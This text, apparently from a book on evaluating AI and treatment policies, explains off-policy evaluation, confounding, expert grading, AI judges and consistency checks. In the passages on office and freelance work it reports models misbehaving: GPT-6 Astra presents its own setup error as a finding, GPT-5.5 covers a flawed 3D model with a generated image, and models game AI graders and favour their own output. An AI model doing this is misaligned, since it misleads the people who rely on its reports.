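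3. Move back one decision and fit a model of the reward at that step plus the value of the state that followed: Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)].
4. Continue to the first decision, then average V over the patients' starting states.

In the five-decision example, about 2,000 of the 10,000 patients got B at each decision, and FQE can learn from all of them. It can combine one patient's first decision with another patient's second.

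This requires the recorded state to include everything relevant. If repeated doses of B build up in the body and the records omit the total dose, the combined histories will be misleading. Adding the total dose to the state brings back the shortage of data, since only about 16 patients got B four times in a row. The model extrapolates where it has few examples, and readers can't tell this from the final figure.

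Some researchers skip FQE and report direct Q-values, which are the values the learning algorithm calculated while choosing its policy. These tend to be too high, because the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often high by luck. If six treatments are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 1.27 too high on average. FQE reduces this problem by fitting a new model after the policy is fixed.

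### Combining the two

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them. For a single decision with reward r, the formula is

V(DR) = (1/n) Σ [V(sᵢ) + wᵢ(rᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

Suppose 20 of 100 patients got B, each with a weight of 5, and the model predicts 70% survival under B. That would mean 14 survivors among the 20, but 16 survived. The correction is 5 × 2 / 100 = 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 80%. With several decisions, the evaluator adds a similar correction at each step, using the weight accumulated up to that step.

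The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the staff's probabilities are right. If the predictions are right, their errors average zero, and weighting them doesn't change that. If the staff's probabilities are right, the correction removes the predictions' bias. The estimate may be wrong on average if both are wrong. If three patients carry all the weight, the correction is about as noisy as importance sampling.

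### Overlap and hidden causes

*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) formally states the two main conditions for a single decision. The first, *overlap*, requires that the staff had some chance of taking every action the evaluation involves, for every kind of patient. The second, that there are no hidden common causes, requires that among patients with the same recorded history, the staff's choice was unrelated to how each patient would have fared under each option.

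The data can reveal poor overlap, but they can't prove the absence of hidden causes. Suppose half of all patients look very ill, and nobody records this. Doctors give a drug to 80% of them and to 20% of the others. It raises survival from 50% to 60% among the very ill and from 90% to 95% among the rest:

| | Estimate from the records | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 67% | 77.5% |
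| Treat nobody | 82% | 70% |

The records make a helpful drug look harmful because most of the people who got it were very ill. This is *confounding*, and collecting more of the same records doesn't reduce it.

An evaluator can calculate how strong a hidden cause would need to be. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, uses the ratio RR between the risks in the two groups (inverted if it is below 1):

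E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, 33% of treated patients died compared with 18% of untreated ones, so RR is 1.83 and E is 3.07. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor would need risk ratios of at least about 3 with both treatment and death, or a stronger link to one if its link to the other is weaker. Looking very ill meets this test, since it was four times as common among treated patients and made death at least five times as likely. An evaluator has to judge whether such a factor is plausible, for instance by comparing the strength it would need with the effects of recorded factors.

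Summarising patients too coarsely can also make it impossible to determine a policy's value from the records. Lee and colleagues proved that a simplified record can always give a policy's exact value only if, for each action, all the histories it merges have the same weight, π/μ. Suppose a hospital combines "low" and "very low" blood pressure into one category, and the two groups are the same size. Doctors gave a drug to half of each group. Across both groups, 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients survived. If a new policy treats only the very low group, its true survival rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, however many records the hospital has.

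Missing outcomes can also bias the result. If 80 of 100 patients are well and 20 are getting worse, but 90% of the well patients and only 50% of the others return a questionnaire, about 88% of the replies will come from well patients. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) develops a form of FQE that infers missing outcomes from the patient's next recorded state. It assumes that, given the outcome, the earlier state and the treatment, whether the outcome was recorded does not depend on the next state.

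### The AI Clinician and its critics

Research on sepsis shows how these problems arise in practice. In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses for a particular patient are often unclear.

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned a dosing policy from intensive care records. It divided each stay into four-hour steps, grouped patients' conditions into clusters, and chose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Using weighted importance sampling, the team estimated that more patients would survive under its policy than under the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it recommended, but the same pattern would appear if the system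 and the doctors agreed mostly about easier cases. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the system as showing that this kind of learning can produce useful treatment recommendations.

Russell Jeter and colleagues challenged this in 2019, objecting that four-hour steps could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jeter's team also showed that the policy depended on how the developers had grouped patients' conditions and that its apparent advantage came partly from the evaluation method.

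Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the other well-known critique, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). Shorter guidelines followed in 2019, covering whether a system has access to all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions, how large the data set effectively is, and whether the system would behave as intended with new patients. Both critiques gave reasons to doubt that the records could show the AI Clinician would help patients, but neither showed that it would harm them.

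### Time steps and misaligned records

Most researchers kept the four-hour step anyway. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 sepsis studies, of which 10 used only four-hour steps. They compared four step lengths on the same 18,377 intensive care stays, about 2,750 of which they kept for testing. The table shows policies trained and tested at the same step length, using the more stable of their two training methods:

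| Step | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% | 306 |

Shorter steps capture more of what happens to a patient, but they leave fewer effective records because the policy has more chances to depart from what the doctors did. Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall. But the doctors' survival rate of 94.1% lies inside all four intervals, so these results don't show that any policy beats the doctors.

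During development, the policies with the smallest effective sample sizes had estimated survival close to 100%, as chance would produce. If 94% of patients survive, two patients picked at random will both survive 88% of the time, so a researcher who picks the policy with the highest estimated survival will tend to pick one judged on a few survivors. Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy.

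Frost and colleagues studied another effect of fixed time steps. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 9:00 and raises the insulin at 9:10. If researchers combine everything from 8:00 to 12:00 into one time step, readings taken after the change can look like reasons for it. To prevent this, some researchers pair each action with readings from the previous time step. But then the 9:00 reading seems to come after the insulin change, as if the insulin had caused the high blood sugar. In real intensive care records, this method reversed the order of more than 70% of the pairs of readings and insulin changes that fell within the same time step.

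They then measured the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. An agent playing the clinician generated records with irregular gaps between decisions. They trained three learning algorithms on these records, both in their original form and with fixed time steps, and ran the resulting policies in the simulator. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician. With records grouped into two-hour or four-hour steps, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's for policies that at best matched the clinician. Its predictions on the original records were fairly accurate.

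This is strong evidence that FQE can fail badly when the records distort timing, because the simulator lets us compare FQE's estimates with each policy's true value. The error may be larger or smaller in hospitals, because real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, whereas the simulated decision times were random. Real records also contain more information about each patient.

### When 500 patients count as two

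Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, applied these methods to a language model. The model, trained to imitate doctors, proposes eight treatments, and a separate model of their value picks one. The researchers derived the exact probability of each final choice, so they could calculate the weights without simulating the system. They tested it on the records of 500 patients, with outcomes scored from −1 for death to 1 for survival and discounted slightly over time:

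| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as modelled from the records | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| New system | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Learner based on the AI Clinician's approach | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Language model without the extra training | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The new system appears to beat the doctors by 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. But by the end of treatment, one patient accounts for two-thirds of the total weight. The other rows show how unreliable the estimates can be in this situation. For the learner based on the AI Clinician, one method gives a result much worse than the doctors' and the other gives a better one. The doubly robust estimate for random treatment is worse than the value would be if every patient had died.

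The two estimates for the new system agree better, but both use the same predictions. Those predictions account for 0.118 of the 0.214 gain, and the weighted corrections account for the other 0.096. The interval is also too narrow because the researchers resampled patients without refitting the models. If two patients have most of the weight, resampling can't show what would have happened to others like them.

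Even a simple model trained only to imitate the doctors had this problem. Its effective sample size was 2.5, because patients went through nearly ten decisions on average and small differences between the model and the estimated behaviour policy compounded with each one.

At a second hospital, with 571 patients, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the doctors' behaviour to limit the weights. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The hospital had sicker patients and the test covered only vasopressor doses, so the blending may not be the only reason for the smaller gain. Still, the comparison with better overlap gave no clear evidence of an improvement. Pei and colleagues describe their results as retrospective estimates and say the system needs prospective evaluation before any clinical use.

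### A stroke study whose gain disappeared

Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026) studied this in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, using a Korean stroke registry with 129,033 admissions. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after new treatment guidelines appeared in 2018. A learned policy chose among six options for preventing blood clots, once during acute treatment and once at discharge.

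Rhee based the reward mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and divided the score by 6, so a gain of 0.167 equals one point on the scale. When evaluated with FQE, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features that excluded the treatments, and used the difference between actual and predicted disability as the reward. Doing the same for early worsening completed the adjustment:

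| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Disability, minus its prediction | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
| Disability and worsening, both minus predictions | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 | 0.001 |
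| Disability at one year, minus its prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 | 0.843 |

For example, suppose half the patients have mild strokes and end with a disability score of 1, and the other half have severe strokes and end with 4, whichever drug they take. Doctors give a gentler drug to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. Patients on that drug then average 1.6, and the others average 3.4. If a model's data capture severity only imperfectly, its estimate of the drug's effect will include part of this difference, so giving the drug to everyone will seem to reduce disability. If we take each patient's final score and subtract the score predicted by their initial condition, every result is zero and the false benefit disappears.

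A model that adjusted fully for severity would estimate the same difference between two given policies with or without the subtraction, because both policies start with the same patients. A large change in that difference suggests that the original estimate mixed the effects of severity with those of treatment. But Rhee also trained a new policy for each reward, so part of the change may come from differences between the policies.

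To find the source of the false gain, Rhee adjusted the two parts of the reward in turn. Adjusting only the three-month outcome lowered the estimate from 0.0101 to −0.0065, and adjusting early worsening as well raised it to 0.0025. The three-month outcome was therefore the main source. A separate analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes from any of the treatments it compared.

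The study also found that direct Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as the FQE estimates across about 450 training runs. For the policy trained on the standard reward, importance sampling had an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894, even with only two decisions. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵, which implies that the model of the doctors' behaviour gave at least one recorded decision a probability of about one in 30 million or less. Since doctors did make that decision, the model's estimate was probably too low.

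Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain the gain. Rhee argues that this check can't detect confounding through the reward. The figure is also a poor measure of hidden confounding because Rhee's conversion to a risk ratio divides the gain by its standard error, so the same gain would get a higher E-value in a larger data set. Rhee calls the values approximate and shows that a different assumption about the standard error would raise the 18.37 to 302.

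The adjustment may have removed some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it could absorb up to 27% of a treatment's effect. The share could be higher, because Rhee describes the 743 features inconsistently. Rhee says they were all available at admission, but also says that a later filtering step removed discharge disability and length of stay, which are known only at discharge. That step applied only to the policy's inputs. If the prediction model kept these two features, the adjustment would have subtracted some of the benefit of acute treatment. Rhee's test for absorption wouldn't reveal this, because the test changed only the final outcomes.

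The p-values are probably too small because they come from 15 evaluations that reused the same patients. The last three-month interval still includes the first estimate of 0.0069, so the study doesn't rule out a gain, but it does make a clinically important one unlikely. Even 0.0101 is only 0.06 points on the disability scale, and Rhee takes one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

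All the data come from one registry of 20 specialist Korean hospitals, where doctors already followed the guidelines closely. About 4,900 patients had no recorded three-month outcome, and their strokes were more severe on average. The task was barely dynamic, since 98.3% of the recorded features stayed the same between the two decisions. Rhee works for a medical AI company. The study is good evidence that confounding through the reward can produce a convincing false gain, but it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

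### A working checklist

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist and notes that nobody has validated it on other data. The following version also draws on the sepsis studies:

1. Check overlap at each decision. Count how often the staff took the recommended action with similar patients, and report the cases where they rarely or never did. Use the original times of measurements and actions where possible. If the analysis needs fixed time steps, check that causes still come before effects.
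2. Report the effective sample size and the largest weight. Rhee uses a minimum of 10% of the records, but the absolute number matters more for precision. If about 85% of patients survive, 100 effective records give a standard error of roughly 3.6 percentage points, and two give about 25.
3. Use several estimators, such as weighted importance sampling, FQE and a doubly robust estimate, and never direct Q-values alone. Disagreement is a clear warning. Agreement is weaker evidence if the estimators share a model or the same distorted records.
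4. Audit the reward. Subtract the outcome predicted from information available before the first decision, keep the policy fixed, and see whether the estimated gain changes. Check whose outcomes are missing as well.
5. Test sensitivity to hidden causes. Ask the staff what they considered that the records omit, and calculate how strong such a factor would have to be to remove the gain. The E-value was designed for a single treatment, so a long series of decisions needs a method that allows hidden causes to act at each step.

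If a policy fails the second check, the evaluator can try a version that changes fewer decisions. That version may bring less benefit, but the records can provide much better evidence about it.

If a policy passes all five checks, it would probably have done better than the staff for the kinds of patients and actions that the records cover well, provided there is no strong hidden cause. That is a good reason to choose it over candidates that failed and to test it prospectively under supervision, but not to let it treat patients on its own, because the records can't rule out hidden causes or show how staff and patients will respond to its advice.

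## Having experts judge the decisions

Simulators and past records measure a policy by its results, which takes many runs because chance affects each one. Experts can often learn more from a single run by examining the decisions themselves. For example, an air traffic instructor can see that a controller left no room for a pilot to respond late, even if the pilot happened to respond at once. But expert judgement is also prone to error. One of the best documented errors is that knowing how a decision turned out changes people's opinion of it.

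### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a heart operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Over seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

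Participants might have suspected that the physician knew more than they had been told, so the researchers also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected the ratings when he turned it down. Participants rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

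The bias can also make people trust the worse decision maker. In another experiment, 111 students imagined a partner drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. The partner drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. In one version both cards were red, and in the other both were black. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to switch, so the partner who lost twice had decided better. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

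Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each seeing only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when a physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Most participants thought outcomes should count, whereas seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had thought they should not. Among the 44 people in the replication who thought outcomes should not count, ratings were still 0.75 points higher after a success than after a failure.

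These experiments used students and members of the public, so expert graders may be less biased. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that seniority weakens the bias in medicine. But they also cite a finding that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even one too narrow to be informative, so experience doesn't seem to remove the bias completely.

Outcomes are useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If a ship runs aground and nobody can find out what the captain saw, the accident is some reason to suspect carelessness. With an AI system, an evaluator can usually replay everything the system received, so the outcome of a single run adds little evidence about whether the system decided well.

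### A controller's course for machines

The air traffic study by Carvell and colleagues shows how much expert judgement can add to a count of outcomes. NATS teaches its new controllers a five-month basic course that follows the UK regulator's requirements. Trainees direct simulated aircraft through a fictional sector called Medway in about 30 practice exercises. The researchers spent a year working with controllers and instructors in workshops to adapt the course for AI agents. Agents can use the practice exercises in the digital twin freely, but like human trainees, they don't see the final exercises until the test.

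The college grades trainees on six competencies, and the researchers kept four of them:

- *Safety* means keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, using instructions that would keep them apart even if the controller said nothing more.
- *Controlling* means guiding aircraft effectively, for instance with accurate turns and timely climbs.
- *Planning* means anticipating how traffic will develop and preparing for it.
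- *Coordination* means handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height.

They left out radio communication, because the agents send instructions through software, and human factors such as a trainee's resilience after mistakes.

Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched. For each exercise, the instructor wrote a report and graded each competency on a four-level scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered the reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There was no fixed pass mark. An assessor usually forgives a small, isolated error but not a repeated flaw in technique. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

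The researchers tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon plans a series of positions and heights for each aircraft and uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe, efficient routes.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
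| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

In comments on safety, the assessor reported no losses of separation for either agent, meaning that no two aircraft came closer than the minimum distances. But the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured that the aircraft would stay apart, and listed six such failures and one unsafe instruction for Hawk. An evaluator who counted only losses of separation would have missed these problems and given both agents a perfect score.

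Suppose an aircraft has to climb through the height of another whose path it will cross. An agent tells the first aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, predicting that it will be 1,200 feet above the second when they cross. If the pilot starts the climb 30 seconds late, the gap is only 450 feet. A trained controller would keep the first aircraft at least 1,000 feet below the second until they had passed, or turn one of them behind the other, both of which work even if the pilot is slow.

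Three exercises without a loss of separation are also weak evidence of safety. An agent that lost separation in a third of such exercises would complete three without a loss 30% of the time. Unsafe instructions are more common than losses of separation, so an expert who can recognise unsafe instructions needs far fewer runs to find a problem.

This argument assumes that instructions that instructors object to lead to more losses, which the study didn't test. An evaluator could test this by replaying those instructions in the twin with slower pilots and different climb rates, and checking whether more losses follow them than follow the instructions the instructors approved.

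Hawk's developers also learned from the written comments what to change. In January, the assessor noted that three aircraft had not reached their agreed exit heights and that plans were often too short-term. After the developers revised the rules, every aircraft reached its exit height and Hawk positioned aircraft earlier to avoid conflicts. However, the study describes only three exercises for assessing agents, so the August test apparently used the same ones as January's. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to new exercises.

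### What one expert's grade is worth

A grade is useful only if another expert would probably have given a similar one. To test whether instructors agree, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each run independently. The mean Spearman rank correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both figures were far higher than for randomly shuffled grades. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

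The two statistics are nearly the same measurement. For m graders and no tied ranks,

mean ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven graders, a W of 0.64 corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.58. A W of 0.14 would correspond to a mean correlation of zero, so W is not a percentage of agreement.

A correlation of 0.59 means that two instructors would put two randomly chosen runs in the same order about 71% of the time, assuming that the scores are roughly normally distributed and have no ties. Guessing would achieve 50%. One instructor's grade is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two similar agents. Averaging several grades helps. If r is the reliability of one grader's scores, the reliability of the average of k graders is

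kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Using 0.59 for r, three graders reach about 0.81 and seven reach 0.91.

The agreement also depends on how much the graded runs differ in quality. If the 19 runs varied widely, instructors could easily agree on much of the ranking, and they would agree less about equally skilled agents. Rank correlations also ignore how severely instructors grade, so two instructors can rank the runs identically even if one fails every run. Severity doesn't seem to have been a major problem here, because the researchers got similar results from a statistic that accounts for it.

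When the agents themselves were assessed, a single instructor observed each run. The finding that safety was unsatisfactory is still better supported than a grade alone would be, because the reports identify particular errors and other experts can review the same moments in the recording.

### Good decisions that look wrong

Experts may mark down a good solution because it is unfamiliar. In the first round, Falcon scored lower than Hawk on controlling. Carvell and colleagues explain that Falcon tends to look for highly optimised routes instead of the orderly, repeatable methods the college teaches, while Hawk's rules came partly from controllers. The marks alone can't show whether Falcon's routes were worse or only unfamiliar.

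One reply is that familiar methods are valuable when people share the work. A controller who takes over from an agent has to understand its plan quickly, and controllers in the next sector have to anticipate what it will send them. A route that saves 30 seconds of flight may not be worth using if a colleague needs a minute to understand it. I think this is a good reason for an air traffic agent to use familiar methods, but familiarity matters much less for a system that orders stock overnight by itself.

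Graders can mark predictability separately from safety and efficiency. If a grader calls an unfamiliar decision unsafe, the evaluator can ask how it could go wrong and then test that situation in a simulator.

The problem is worse if the system is better than its judges. An expert who considered only one day at a time would mark the two-day shop's optimal first order of 2 as a mistake. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first thought one of its moves was an error, but it won the game. Experts may still recognise serious faults in a system that outperforms them, but they can't reliably rank several such systems. The evaluator then needs checks that work even when no judge is good enough.

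### Grading models on an employer's own work

Experts can still find many faults in AI systems' office work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

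The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mainly the easier criteria and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator who checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed the error.

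*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results from a newer round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The hand grading seems to have revealed a difference that the index doesn't show. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the main findings.

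The scores would be easier to interpret if Epoch's staff also graded employees' first drafts without knowing who wrote them, since managers often send back human work too. OpenAI used a blind comparison in GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, expert graders compared a model's work with a human professional's and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other.

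The GDPval experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If graders used all three verdicts equally often, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be 0.57. If they almost never declared a tie and otherwise split evenly, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.42. Either way, a single comparison is weak evidence about which piece of work is better.

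### Language models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so developers often have a language model do the grading. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. Despite these similar rates, the model and human graders aren't interchangeable, because averaging grades from different people partly cancels out their errors. A model that is too lenient will inflate the average no matter how much work it grades.

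The Center for AI Safety found this problem with its Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. Human evaluators decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the evaluators accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's. An AI judge ranked the models correctly, but its score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8.

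A high rate of agreement can hide an error this large. Suppose human graders accept 15 of 240 projects, and an AI judge accepts the same 15 plus 30 others. They agree on 210 projects, or 88%, but the AI judge's score is three times what it should be. Kappa is a better warning, at only 0.45, and comparing the two acceptance rates shows the problem directly.

The Center for AI Safety explains that judging this work requires opening the files in professional software, which current agents use badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5's 3D model of a building was flawed, but it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the building. A judge has to inspect the 3D model to notice the flaws.

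AI judges may have improved since that test. The best human-graded score on the index rose from 15.8% in July 2026 to 41.3% on 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). A model that uses design software better should also be better at checking design files, but the work it checks may contain subtler faults. An evaluator should therefore test each new judge against human grades on the kind of work it will assess.

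Language models have other biases as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, showed that models could favour longer answers or whichever answer came first. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own work. A system may also learn to produce what AI graders rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at this. That is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it is another reason to keep some human grading.

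An AI judge can still save a lot of work if experts grade a random sample of the same runs:

estimate = judge's average on all runs + (experts' average − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 30% of 1,000 runs. Experts grade 100 of them and pass 12, while the judge passes 28 of the same 100. The corrected estimate is 30% + 12% − 28% = 14%. The correction removes the judge's average bias, much as doubly robust estimation corrects a model's predictions. It reduces chance error only if the judge's grades correlate closely enough with the experts'.

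### Running an expert assessment

Suppose a hospital wants doctors to assess a system that adjusts insulin doses. The evaluator could collect decisions by the system and by staff, and show the doctors each patient's record up to the decision, followed by the dose. The doctors shouldn't see what happened next. If they review a whole stay, each new blood sugar reading shows how the previous dose worked, so they should give each dose a final grade before seeing the next reading.

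The doctors also shouldn't know whether a person or the system chose the dose. Removing names may not be enough, because unusually precise doses or instant responses can reveal that a machine made the decision. The evaluator can ask the doctors to guess who made each decision. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed. When a developer submits a revised system, the evaluator should mix the new version's decisions with the old version's, so that doctors don't rate the new one higher just because they expect an improvement.

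At least three doctors should grade each decision independently before discussing it. Each doctor should grade both human and machine decisions, so that a strict doctor doesn't lower the marks of only one side. The doctors should also give written reasons that identify the information the decision maker overlooked or the harm the dose risked. These reasons help the developer fix faults and help the evaluator distinguish a dangerous dose from one that a doctor just wouldn't have chosen.

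The evaluator should report agreement separately for each competency, along with how severe each grader was. Comparing the grades with average results over many simulated runs is also useful. If doctors prefer one policy but another keeps patients' blood sugar in range more often, the doctors may be misjudging an unfamiliar method, or they may have noticed a risk that the simulator leaves out. Their written reasons should help the evaluator find out which.

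## Checks that need no known right answer

An evaluator can sometimes prove that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose a chess program rates a position as won for White, but rates the same position with the two sides exchanged as a draw. Even a weak player can see that at least one rating is wrong, so such checks are useful for systems that outperform every available judge.

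### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is a means of telling whether a program's output is correct. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discusses programs that have no practical oracle, such as those written to calculate answers that nobody knew. Testers now call the lack of a practical oracle the *oracle problem*.

In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which checks a program without a known right answer by comparing several of its outputs with one another. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates the method with a program that calculates factorials (n! = 1 × 2 × … × n). A tester may not know 50!, but 51! must be 51 times as large. If the program's two outputs don't have that ratio, at least one is wrong.

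A *metamorphic relation*, or *consistency check*, has two parts. P is a relation between inputs, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the correct outputs. A system f passes if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs satisfy P and the outputs violate Q, at least one output is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. Passing doesn't prove the outputs are right, because a program that always returned twice the true factorial would still have the right ratio between outputs every time. *Gimitest* (2026) notes that these relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

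### Chess positions and bail decisions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this approach for models that people can no longer mark. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). None of the following changes should affect the rating by more than a tiny amount:

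| Change | Positions tested | Rating differs by over 0.25 | Rating differs by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White and Black | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

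Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But testing random positions understates how many failures a determined tester can find. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the largest differences. With Leela at a higher search setting, rotating or mirroring random boards changed the rating by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of cases. In three runs, the algorithm raised that share to between 0.08% and 0.2%.

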